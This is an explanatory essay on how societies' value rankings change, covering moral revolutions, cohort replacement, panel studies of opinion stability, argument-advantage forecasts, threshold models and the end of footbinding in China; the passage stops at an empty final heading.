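# How value systems change: moral revolutions, moral colonisation and moral cross-fertilisation

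## Value systems, rankings and the ways a ranking can change

A society's value system is what it treats as good or bad, whose interests it counts, and which goods it puts first when they conflict. This order of priority is its ranking, or hierarchy, of values. Value systems differ from place to place and change over time. The philosopher John Danaher gives an example in *Axiological Futurism*. For a very long time, most societies held that slaves and women were morally inferior to property-owning men. That view largely collapsed over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, though it lingers in places. Sexual morality has sometimes changed faster, as in Ireland, where the traditional Catholic code lost its authority within a lifetime.

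Scholars were late to study moral change. Eriksen and Hämäläinen write in *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology* that philosophers from Plato onwards mostly looked for what is universal and unchanging in ethics, while anthropologists treated moral change as part of social change. Much of the vocabulary is recent, and some of it is still disputed.

### What people accept and what is right

The definition above is descriptive. It covers what people in a society accept, whether or not they are right to accept it. The French anthropologist Louis Dumont, in *On Value* (1980), thought the word "value" useful for this reason, since one can speak of our values and their values, but hardly of our good and their good. Danaher's blog essay *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020) likewise treats a moral revolution as a change in social beliefs and practices, not in moral truth, if there is such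 a thing. Someone who believes in eternal moral truths can still study value change, because people's awareness of those truths and their attitude to them have plainly varied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes a debate between monists, who hold that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralists, who hold that there are several that cannot be reduced to one. That debate is about what is really valuable, whereas this section is about how societies rank values. A society could treat one value as supreme even if the pluralists are correct.

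Some critics doubt that people can describe a value they do not hold. Dumont reports the argument that nobody really understands a value without holding it, and replies that if this were so, cultures could not communicate at all, yet they evidently do, if badly. Danaher answers with an analogy from the history of science. A historian can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, without believing in it.

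### The parts of a value system and how they change

Danaher calls a theory of good and bad an axiology, and gives it four elements. The first is a list of goods and bads. The second is the moral subjects, the beings whose benefit or harm counts. The third is the relations among these, including which goods and subjects matter most, and which goods matter for their own sake or only as means. The fourth is the attitude people ought to take towards what they value. Two people who both prize freedom may differ in this attitude, if one wants as much freedom in the world as possible and the other refuses to violate anybody's freedom, even to increase the total.

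Rules of right and wrong are not on the list, but Danaher thinks they follow from it. For example, people who do not believe that an animal's suffering counts will see no direct moral question in how they treat animals. He concedes that Kantian philosophers would put the rules first, and he leaves the dispute open. The distinction is useful for describing change either way, because rules can change while values stay the same. Eriksen and Hämäläinen give the example of COVID-19. Visiting elderly relatives at Diwali, Eid or Christmas had been a family duty, but within months many families faced a moral demand to stay away, even though the underlying values of care and not harming those nearby had not changed.

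Danaher describes three ways an axiology can change. People can add a good or a bad to the list or remove one, as industrial societies did when religion lost influence and many people stopped regarding premarital sex as bad. They can widen the circle of those who count morally or narrow it, as fascism did. Or they can re-rank what is already there. *The Mechanics of Moral Change* suggests that differences between societies often come from ranking shared values differently. The categories overlap, and Danaher admits that the end of slavery could be described as widening the circle or as re-ranking people already inside it.

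*Future value change*, by the philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2022), argues that the scheme is a little too static. Danaher draws his possible goods from a fairly fixed stock, but the range of values people have held over history seems open-ended. Sustainability became a widely endorsed value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy changed from a physical notion to an informational one under the same name. Reinterpretation of this kind should be added to Danaher's three changes, because it can alter how people act without changing which values they hold or how they rank them.

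### One pregnancy, two orders

Suppose the members of a society value chastity (no sex outside marriage), family duty (relatives look after one another) and personal autonomy (adults run their own lives). An unmarried, pregnant woman of twenty wants to stay in her parents' house and raise her child there. Chastity is a reason for her to leave, because her parents should not appear to condone sex outside marriage. Family duty is a reason for them to look after her and the child. Autonomy is a reason to let her decide. To keep the example simple, we assume that people act on the highest-ranked value that applies.

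| Order of priority | Verdict | What remains of the lower values |
|---|---|---|
| Chastity, family duty, autonomy | She must leave | Her parents pay for her keep; she may choose which aunt to go to |
| Autonomy, family duty, chastity | She stays and raises the child | Her parents owe her help; they may still regret how it came about |

The verdict flips, yet everybody in both societies holds all three values.

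Three values can be ranked in six ways. In the two rankings that put chastity first, the woman is sent away, and in the other four she stays at home. A ranking can therefore change a good deal without any visible result. If a society moves from "family duty, chastity, autonomy" to "autonomy, family duty, chastity", she still stays at home, but the reason changes from "she is our daughter" to "it is her life". The change would be visible if she wanted to place the child for adoption and her parents wanted to raise it, because the two rankings would then lead to opposite decisions.

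Removal could also have produced the first flip. Hopster says that chastity has lost much of its moral significance in the West since the 1960s, and that birth outside marriage, which was heavily moralised in England until the early twentieth century, arguably has none there now. We can tell removal from demotion by looking at cases where nothing else is at stake. People who have only demoted chastity will still admire those who keep to it and feel some regret over a lapse, while people who have dropped it will feel no regret.

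Real families also behave less neatly than the rule in the example suggests. The anthropologist Joel Robbins (2016) observes that people mostly compromise when values conflict. When asked about a colleague's paper, for example, they are a little polite and a little honest. The parents might send their daughter to an aunt for six months and then take the baby in as a "cousin". This would serve each of the three values a little and none of them fully, and an outsider would have trouble inferring any ranking from it.

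### Hierarchy as priority and hierarchy as limit

So far "hierarchy" has meant a ranking in which a lower value governs whenever no higher value is at stake. Dumont used the word in a stronger sense, holding that each culture has a paramount value that shapes the place of all the others. Robbins (2007) argues in *Between Reproduction and Freedom* that people therefore develop a lesser value only as far as it does not contradict a greater one, and express it almost fully only in contexts that matter less. His example is equality in Western liberal societies, where liberty ranks higher. Equality of opportunity, which helps individuals become different from one another, is a well-developed idea. Equality of outcome is not, and people pursue it seriously only in private settings such as the family, where parents try to love and treat all their children equally.

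Dumont adds that the higher term of a pair can "encompass" its contrary, as the English word "man" has stood both for males and for humanity. He also allows for reversals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's entry on values, his account of the Indian caste system ranks the Brahman above the king because purity is paramount, but puts the king first in political matters. Dumont assigns the two rankings to different levels, of which the political is the lower, so they don't contradict each other as they would seem to in a simple list of priorities.

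The two senses of hierarchy explain the parents' response to the pregnancy differently. On the priority view, parents who send their daughter away feel a duty to keep her but set it aside for something more important. On Dumont's view, where chastity is paramount it has already shaped what family duty means, so the parents feel a duty to protect the family's name and believe they have done right by the family in sending her away. People in that society may have real autonomy in choosing a trade, for example, but not in sexual matters. Where autonomy is paramount, chastity survives as a way of life that some people choose, and their neighbours respect it because they chose it.

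In the priority case, a reformer can appeal to a duty the parents already feel, but in Dumont's case the reformer must first persuade them that family duty means something else.

Critics have complained that Dumont makes cultures look too orderly and too static. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology considers this partly unfair, given the reversals he describes, but faults him for not explaining what moves individuals to pursue a value at all. To address the static picture, Robbins draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who saw modern life as divided into spheres (economic, political, erotic and so on), each with its own ultimate value and all in conflict. Robbins argues that people follow moral routine when a ranking is settled and feel themselves choosing when it is not. In a later article, *Monism, pluralism and the structure of value relations*, he holds that every society contains both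 settled rankings and open conflicts. If so, fieldwork is needed to establish whether a given society has a single order of values.

### Causes and kinds of change

Danaher sorts the causes of value change into intellectual and material drivers. Intellectual drivers are changes in how people think about their values, as when somebody points out an inconsistency or follows a belief to its consequences. They also include persuasion without argument, such as the example of an attractive person or the fear of staying the same. Material drivers are changes in the circumstances of life, above all in technology. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that slavery was legally abolished after industrialisation had begun to replace some of the labour. He doubts that any change is purely intellectual or purely material. In the pregnancy case, a sermon on the cruelty of turning out a daughter would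 be an intellectual driver, and a wage on which she could raise the child alone would be a material driver that might well make the sermon easier to accept.

Several terms describe the resulting changes. A moral revolution is a radical change in a society's moral beliefs and practices, whether or not it is an improvement. Moral reform is a deliberate change to particular rules that leaves the underlying outlook in place. For example, a parliament might let children born outside marriage inherit while its members still think the mothers did wrong. Moral drift is change that nobody planned, as when, without any campaign, one family after another stops sending daughters away.

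"Moral revolution" is an established term with a disputed meaning. In *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues surveyed about twenty years of philosophical writing and found broad agreement that a moral revolution is collective and in some sense radical or deep. Several of the philosophers they surveyed add that attitudes and behaviour must both change. These philosophers disagree about whether a revolution has to be fast or intended, and whether the word implies progress. The terms "reform" and "drift" also appear in this literature, chiefly in the work of the philosopher Robert Baker, who distinguishes them from revolution partly by intention.

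"Moral colonisation" and "moral cross-fertilisation" have no agreed definition. Moral colonisation is the displacement of one society's values by another's through unequal power. It need not involve settlers; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of colonialism, includes indirect control among the ways one country exercises power over another. Because it requires displacement, moral colonisation is narrower than "moral imperialism", a charge people level even at criticism of another culture. Moral cross-fertilisation is borrowing between value systems. The borrowers remake the values they adopt, and influence can run both ways.

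One episode can fit several of these terms. The Urapmin, a group of about 390 people in Papua New Guinea whom Robbins studied, came under colonial rule only in the late 1940s. In the late 1970s, during a revival across the highlands, all of them converted to a charismatic Christianity within about a year. Eriksen and Hämäläinen call this a moral revolution, and it was one on almost any definition. Given the colonial background, it was arguably also moral colonisation, though Western missionaries never worked among the Urapmin directly. The case for cross-fertilisation is weaker. Robbins insists that the Urapmin took on a new culture centred on the individual's salvation, rather than just fitting Christian symbols into old ideas. Their older ethic of maintaining relationships survived beside it because they still lived by gardening and hunting together. When Robbins lived among them in the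 1990s, neither ethic had become subordinate to the other.

### How to tell what a society's ranking is

Between 1949 and 1955 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn ran a Harvard project to compare the values of five communities in New Mexico: Navaho, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the project produced good descriptions of each community but no workable way to compare them. Dumont thought the comparison failed because the researchers had broken each value system into separate items and lost the relations between them.

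Opinion surveys run the same risk. They show what large numbers of people say they approve of and, when the same question is repeated over decades, when their answers changed. But if an interviewer asked members of the two imaginary societies whether chastity, family duty and autonomy matter, most people in both would say yes to all three. Only questions that force a choice between values bear on the ranking, and even those require respondents to mean the same thing by their answers. Parents in either society might say "family comes first", with one couple thinking of the family's name and the other of their daughter. Respondents may also hide what they think. Dumont's own objection is more fundamental, since he held that some values are part of how people perceive the world and are never seen as options. People who honour the right hand above the left, for example, have not compared the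 two and stated a preference.

Laws are dated, and they show which of two conflicting values officials will enforce. Klenk and colleagues note that moral revolutions are often, though not necessarily, reflected in the law, so court records may help scholars trace them afterwards. But a statute can stay in force after people abandon the belief behind it, or pass before most people agree with it. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, warns of moralities that are only a "hollow shell", repeated in official pronouncements and ignored in private.

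Behaviour is harder to fake. The anthropologist David Graeber proposed effort as the measure. If Americans devote 7 percent of their creative energies in a year to making cars, that is how much cars matter to them. In the case of the pregnancy, this would mean looking at how much money and standing with the neighbours the parents give up to keep their daughter at home or to hide her. But conduct reflects circumstances as well as values. Parents may keep her at home because they put her autonomy first, or because they have no aunt to send her to.

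## Gradual change: new generations, changed minds and arguments that win over time

Average opinion on a practice such as divorce can shift in two ways. People can change their minds. Even if nobody does, the average will shift as older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, a cohort being everyone born within the same span of years.

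### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose a country's adults fall into an earlier-born and a later-born group, and that over some decades approval of sex before marriage rises from 36% to 54%. A simple formula divides the 18 points between the two processes:

total change = sum of (change in each cohort's share × its average approval) + sum of (its average share × change in its approval)

"Average" here means the midpoint between the start and the end of the period. The first sum is the contribution of replacement and the second is the contribution of changed minds.

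| Group | Share of adults | Approval | Replacement | Changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-born | 60% → 40% | 20% → 30% | −20 × 25% = −5 | 50% × 10 = +5 |
| Later-born | 40% → 60% | 60% → 70% | +20 × 65% = +13 | 50% × 10 = +5 |
| All adults | 100% | 36% → 54% | +8 | +10 |

Using the midpoints makes the two parts add up exactly. The midpoints matter when approval changes at different speeds in different cohorts. If approval among the later-born had risen from 60% to 80%, replacement would have contributed 8 points using the starting levels, 10 using the final levels and 9 using the midpoints.

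Replacement changes approval slowly and only up to a limit. It added 8 points, which is the 40-point gap between the groups multiplied by the fifth of the population that shifted from earlier-born to later-born. If nobody had changed their mind, the later-born would have had to grow from 40% to 85% of adults to produce the same 18-point rise, and approval would have stopped at 60% even after all the earlier-born had died.

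Neither part shows what caused the change. Whatever made people born later more approving probably happened when they were young, so a large replacement effect today may be the delayed result of something thirty years ago. The 10 points for changed minds are a net figure, which would be the same whether 10% of people had switched one way or 30% had switched one way and 20% the other. They may also include people who approved all along and only now admit it, which matters for the threshold models of sudden change.

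### How often adults change their minds

To track how individuals change, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed repeated interviews from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, covering 183 items from church attendance to abortion. Between 2006 and 2014, GSS interviewers asked each of three groups of people the same questions three times over four years.

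They compared two accounts of what happens between interviews. In the first, "active updating", a person's answer is her previous answer plus whatever has influenced her since, so that any change becomes her new starting point. In the other, "settled dispositions", she has a fixed tendency, and departures from it are passing moods or misread questions. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first answer adds nothing. If they are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides. The model that Kiley and Vaisey fitted to each item allows for both:

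expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are. The important number is φ, which is 0.5 if everybody's views are settled and rises towards 1 as more people update theirs.

One survey item was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If those switches were all noise, about half of them, or 129 people, should have given their new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. This item still showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

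About 40% of the 183 items showed no sign that people had updated their views. On most items, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. Most opinions on gender, family, race and sex seemed to have settled by the age of 18. The same pattern, if anything stronger, holds across more than 500 questions in the General Social Survey (GSS).

Gay rights were an exception. All six items showed updating, and the one on same-sex marriage showed more than any other in its category. Support for legal marijuana was also rising in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found that most of that change came from generational replacement. They attribute the difference to the prominence of gay rights and to politicians such as Barack Obama who publicly changed their position. Few issues can be that prominent at once, so their explanation implies that opinion can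 change that fast on only a few.

National polls also show that many Americans must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage. Gallup found that 27% supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, according to Fortune (2026), and support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. Even if new adults had replaced half of the population in that time, they would have had to be 88 points more favourable than the people they replaced for replacement alone to produce the 44-point rise.

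The general finding of stability needs some qualification. Measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5. If an event moved everybody the same distance in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. Small changes also add up. If 1% of adults changed every two years, and they were different people each time, a fifth of adults would have changed after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and argues that lasting change occurs in adulthood, particularly after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change when they should ask how much. On the evidence so far, an adult's moral opinions are a good guide to what she will think in four years, but a weaker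 one over forty.

### Why opinion might drift in one direction

American opinion on many moral questions has drifted in a liberal direction for decades, although generational replacement and persuasion could each move opinion either way. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and a group of Swedish researchers explain the drift by the kinds of argument available to each side.

They start from moral foundations theory in psychology, which sorts moral arguments by the concern they appeal to. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they concern what happens to individuals. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" because they protect a group and its order. In questionnaires, nearly everyone accepts individualizing arguments, but binding arguments appeal mainly to conservatives. The researchers therefore say that the side with more individualizing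 arguments on an issue has an "argument advantage".

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model behind this idea. In an example with 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, each group is evenly split on gay marriage. In one round of conversation, everyone hears an argument from a randomly chosen person, and one in ten opponents who hear an argument that appeals to them change their minds.

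- Of the 500 liberals against gay marriage, 250 hear a case for it and 25 switch. Of the 500 in favour, 250 hear the case against, which appeals to purity and authority. Suppose that it persuades only one liberal in 25, so that 10 switch. Support among liberals rises by 15.
- Both kinds of argument appeal to conservatives, so 25 switch each way and nothing changes.
- In the next round slightly more than half of all arguments favour gay marriage, because more liberals now do. Conservatives begin to move too, at first by less than one person per round.

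In the model, the change among conservatives equals d × s × q × (l − c), where d is the chance of hearing an argument, s the chance that it persuades, q the proportion of liberals in the population, and l and c the levels of support among liberals and conservatives. Conservatives' support moves toward the liberals' level but lags behind it, and it moves only because the two groups talk to each other. If conservatives talked only among themselves, q would be zero in their conversations and their opinions would not change.

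The model also implies that opinion changes faster on some issues than on others. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a first test on 74 issues. Support for gay rights rose fast because the arguments against it were mostly about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved slowly because both sides had strong arguments about harm or fairness.

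### Forecasts and a test in 94 societies

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast how 102 American opinions would change up to 2030. To measure argument advantage, they showed people a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and asked which ones could support each side of an issue. Supporters and opponents of a position largely agreed on the answers.

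The 2021 GSS made it possible to check the forecasts for 60 of the opinions. They got the direction of change right for 68% of these, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their average squared error was 29.7, a small improvement on the 32.7 for a forecast of no change. Extending past trends did equally well. The pandemic had forced the survey online and cut its response rate from 60% to 17%, and the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had probably shifted some opinions abruptly. When the researchers left out 14 items connected with those events, the success rate rose to 76%, though they had not planned that analysis. The theory does better over longer periods. Using data up to 2010, it would have predicted opinion in 2018 with less than half the squared error of a no-change forecast.

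The 2025 paper extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. Strimling and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between an opinion's argument advantage and its rate of change worldwide. Opinion tended to move away from positions with an advantage in binding arguments. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage and rose fastest. The odds that a respondent would call it justifiable nearly doubled each decade, which would take a country from 20% to about 32% in ten years. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people relied more on individualizing arguments, although the evidence was weaker.

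Some of the theory's predictions failed. Individualizing arguments strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing immigration raised practical worries, which a theory about fixed arguments leaves out. They do not discuss another failed prediction in their results. Individualizing arguments count against parents beating their children, yet acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 countries with data.

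The evidence for the theory is weaker outside the United States. The researchers measured argument advantage only among Americans and Greeks, online and in English, and then applied those measurements to all 94 societies. Some countries had only two surveys on a given question, and the Global South had fewer surveys than the North. The theory also depends on open debate. Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments are not enough unless people are discussing the question. The team therefore excluded societies with severe restrictions on speech from its main 2025 analysis, though the correlation held when it included them.

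A correlation across issues does not show that the arguments caused the change, either. Experiments on whether individualizing arguments are more persuasive have had mixed results. Jansson and Strimling tested the idea on 375 people and nine issues in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025). According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while the others mostly persuaded conservatives. This supports the mechanism, but only on a small scale and over a short time.

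A harder problem is that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over decades. People today readily see gay marriage as a matter of fairness, but it is much less clear that people in 1950 would have classified the arguments that way. If they would not have, the reinterpretation that Hopster describes came first, and the theory explains only the later part of the change.

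The theory is about people changing their minds, so it also seems to conflict with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults rarely do. But by a rough calculation, few adults would need to. In the worldwide data, the odds of accepting sex before marriage rose by about a quarter per decade. In a country split evenly on the question, that is five or six points in ten years, or about one point every two years. If 1% of adults changed their minds for good in those two years, all in the same direction, that would account for nearly all of the rise, and replacement could supply the rest. Arguments may also persuade mainly the young, in which case their effect would show up as replacement.

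Recent American polls fit the theory less well. Gallup's May 2026 survey put support for same-sex marriage at 65%, six points below its peak. FOX6's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that 62% called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, the lowest share since 2016. Only 37% of Republicans now support same-sex marriage, while Fortune describes the views of Democrats and independents as largely stable. Gallup reported in 2025 that Republican support had fallen for three years in a row.

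Each poll covers only about a thousand people, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But younger adults are more supportive than older ones, so generational replacement should have pushed the figure up. If the fall is real, more people turned against same-sex marriage than came round to it. Some of the decline among Republicans may reflect supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, since Kiley and Vaisey found that people do make lasting changes in party allegiance, but that would not lower the national figure. In the model, conservatives cannot move away from a position that liberals support more than they do. Strimling's group would presumably treat the fall as a temporary shock on top of a long-term trend. Comparing their forecasts for 2030 with actual opinion will be a fair test of that view.

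### Security and self-expression

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed value change to living conditions. People who grow up worrying about food, work or violence put economic and physical security first, and tend to value obedience and conformity. As a society becomes richer and safer, people take survival for granted and care more about self-expression, individual rights and the environment. Inglehart thought that people form their basic priorities before adulthood, so his theory implies that values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. An economic boom should affect a country's values once the children raised during it have grown up.

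Modernisation theory fits well with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults' views tend to be settled. It also offers an explanation for why some societies contain more people who respond mainly to individualizing arguments, a question the argument theory leaves open. Strimling and colleagues accept that Inglehart's self-expression values could be understood in those terms, but object that modernisation theorists have never explained why attitudes to homosexuality change faster than attitudes to abortion. Both theories could be right if security determines how receptive a society is and arguments determine which of its opinions change first. They differ over what happens if living standards stop rising, since on the argument theory opinion keeps changing as long as people keep discussing the issues.

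Inglehart's claim is hard to test because the likely causes arrived together. Nintil's *Why values change* points out that wealth, technology, measured intelligence, freedom from disease and liberal values tend to occur in the same places.

### Countries moving apart

National values have moved apart since the World Values Survey began in 1981. In the 76 countries with at least two rounds of survey data up to 2022, national averages diverged on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Values concerning individual freedom diverged most, and the widest gap opened between rich Western countries and the rest. These results count against the idea that security leads everywhere to the same values, because countries should then become more alike as they grow richer.

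Hong Kong and Canada grew equally rich between 2000 and 2020, but their views on homosexuality moved further apart. Income per head in both rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. In Europe, richer countries have values further from the world average, but there is no clear relationship like this in Asia and Africa. Neighbouring countries have become more similar in their values, and countries with a similar religious make-up also tend to share values.

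A defender of Inglehart could reply that Hong Kong became rich later, so more of its older residents grew up poor, and that its values will catch up as those residents die. The defender could say the same of the Gulf states, which have had high incomes for only a few generations.

Divergence between societies counts less against the argument theory than it seems to, because societies changing at the same rate can move apart before they converge. Suppose acceptance of homosexuality starts at 30% in one society and 10% in another, and the odds of acceptance grow in both at the worldwide rate found by Strimling and colleagues. After twenty years, acceptance is 61% and 29%, and the gap has widened from 20 points to 32. After forty years, acceptance is 85% and 60%, and the gap has narrowed to 25. The gap widens at first because the society that starts ahead reaches the steep part of the S-shaped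 curve earlier. In the survey data, divergence was fastest in the early rounds and then levelled off. This is what one would expect if the leading societies were nearing the top of the curve, but it would also happen if the causes of divergence had weakened for some other reason.

Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on obedience. When the survey first covered each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named it as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, the figures were 18% and 49%. Neither a time lag nor a slower start can account for the rise in Pakistan. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) also found mixed changes when it compared 150 norms in 90 societies with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most inconsiderate and the most vulgar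 behaviour. A growing concern for harm could explain why they had become stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, but the change on vulgarity is harder to explain if concern for purity is declining.

One explanation for values moving in opposite directions is that people adopt or reject them partly because of who else holds them. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, studied Europe from 1990 to 2014 and found that a new cultural divide had formed alongside the new geopolitical one, most clearly over values of individual freedom. If Europeans on one side come to see sexual freedom as the other side's value, they may give less weight to a good argument for it.

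## Sudden change: thresholds, hidden opinions and tipping points

Generational replacement and persuasion usually shift average opinion by at most a point or two a year. Yet a practice that almost everyone follows can vanish within a decade or two. Threshold models explain how slow changes in opinion can lead to abrupt changes in behaviour.

### A crowd of 100 people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose drawbacks and benefits depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she will act too. For example, joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Cautious people therefore have higher thresholds than reckless or angry people.

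Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there.

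The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by only a hundredth of a point. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, and both reports would be wrong about the people. Nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways, so we can't safely infer what people want from what they do together.

The general rule is that r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will riot next. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

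A strong shared wish to act is not enough to start collective action either. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, each would act once one other person had, but nobody would go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe such a group as waiting in frustration for someone to throw the first rock.

Complete cascades are also fragile. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. By his calculation, about half of these crowds would have one rioter or none, because nobody with the right threshold happened to be there. When he gave friends more influence than strangers, even the crowd in which everyone had rioted most often stopped at one rioter.

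### Opinions that people hide

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained why they might fall unnoticed. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which is when social pressure leads people to say in public what they don't believe in private. A government that looks unshakeable can then lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size.

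The same reasoning applies to a moral rule. Suppose ten households on a street all refuse to visit a neighbour who has had a child outside marriage. Each household's threshold is the number of others that must visit before it will. A household with a threshold of 10 will never visit, since there are only nine others.

| | Thresholds | Average | Households that visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
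| Ten years later | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| The year after that | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |

Over the first ten years, private opinion changes a great deal without any change in behaviour. In the eleventh year one household softens slightly, perhaps because its daughter is pregnant, and the rule collapses. Slow processes that change private opinion, such as generational replacement, can therefore make a sudden change possible without appearing to cause it.

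An observer on the street in the tenth year would have had little warning. Even the residents would have misjudged the situation, because each knew only one household's real opinion. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* attributes the difficulty of prediction to a lack of experimental data for comparing models. If Kuran is right, better data would probably help only partly, because people have a reason to conceal their real opinions and a tiny error in measuring thresholds can reverse the forecast.

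Afterwards, the collapse looks inevitable. People who had hidden their doubts now talk about them, while sincere supporters of the old rule have a reason to keep quiet. A historian will find plenty of discontent and an event that seems to have triggered the collapse, but might have found just as much discontent in places where nothing happened. Kuran told Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer for doing so. That would help explain why they stop so readily once it seems safe.

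### Why no family could stop footbinding alone

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie used a related model to explain the end of footbinding in China. Mothers or other relatives bent a young girl's four smaller toes under her foot and wrapped the foot tightly for years to make it pointed and about four inches long. The process was extremely painful and sometimes fatal. The custom began around the tenth or eleventh century and spread from the imperial court to most of society. The Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847.

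Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Sweden's drivers could all be better off on the right, but a driver who switched alone would have risked a fatal crash, so the whole country had to switch at once, as it did in 1967. In China, parents believed that a daughter needed bound feet to make a proper marriage. Even parents who hated the custom had to consider what would happen to her if other families kept to it.

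The reformers told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, explained the advantages of natural feet, and formed societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered as much as the one about daughters, because it supplied husbands for the daughters.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work in a marriage market of about 100 families. It gives the value of each choice to a family, depending on how many other families choose natural feet.

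| Other families choosing natural feet | Binding, before campaign | Natural feet, before campaign | Binding, after campaign | Natural feet, after campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −2 | −6 |
| 10 | 1 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops binding alone falls from 0 to −10. If slightly more than 20 families stop together, they are better off than when everybody was binding. But each could still do better by resuming it, so a private agreement might not last. A public pledge helps because breaking it would damage the family's honour. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's explanation gives honour a larger role and stresses China's standing in the world.

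Before the campaign, the tipping point is 25 families. Once more than 25 families choose natural feet, that is the better choice even for families that have not pledged. The campaign lowers the tipping point to 10 by changing what people think of foot-binding and natural feet. The 20 families that have already pledged are now more than enough to give the rest a reason to follow.

Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding for their converts in 1874. Western women started a national one for the non-Christian elite in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie reports that the share of females with bound feet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive generations of girls. Broken feet could not be restored, so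 even after the custom ended suddenly for children, the share of adult women with bound feet could fall only as older women died.

On this account, parents need not have changed their ranking of values. They put a good marriage for their daughter first both before and after footbinding ended, but the kind of foot that would secure one changed. Mackie also thinks that general modernisation came too late to be the cause. Footbinding ended in the cities between about 1895 and 1912, yet in one survey of urban marriages, parents still chose the partner in 54% of those made between 1900 and 1938.

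### What women in the villages remembered

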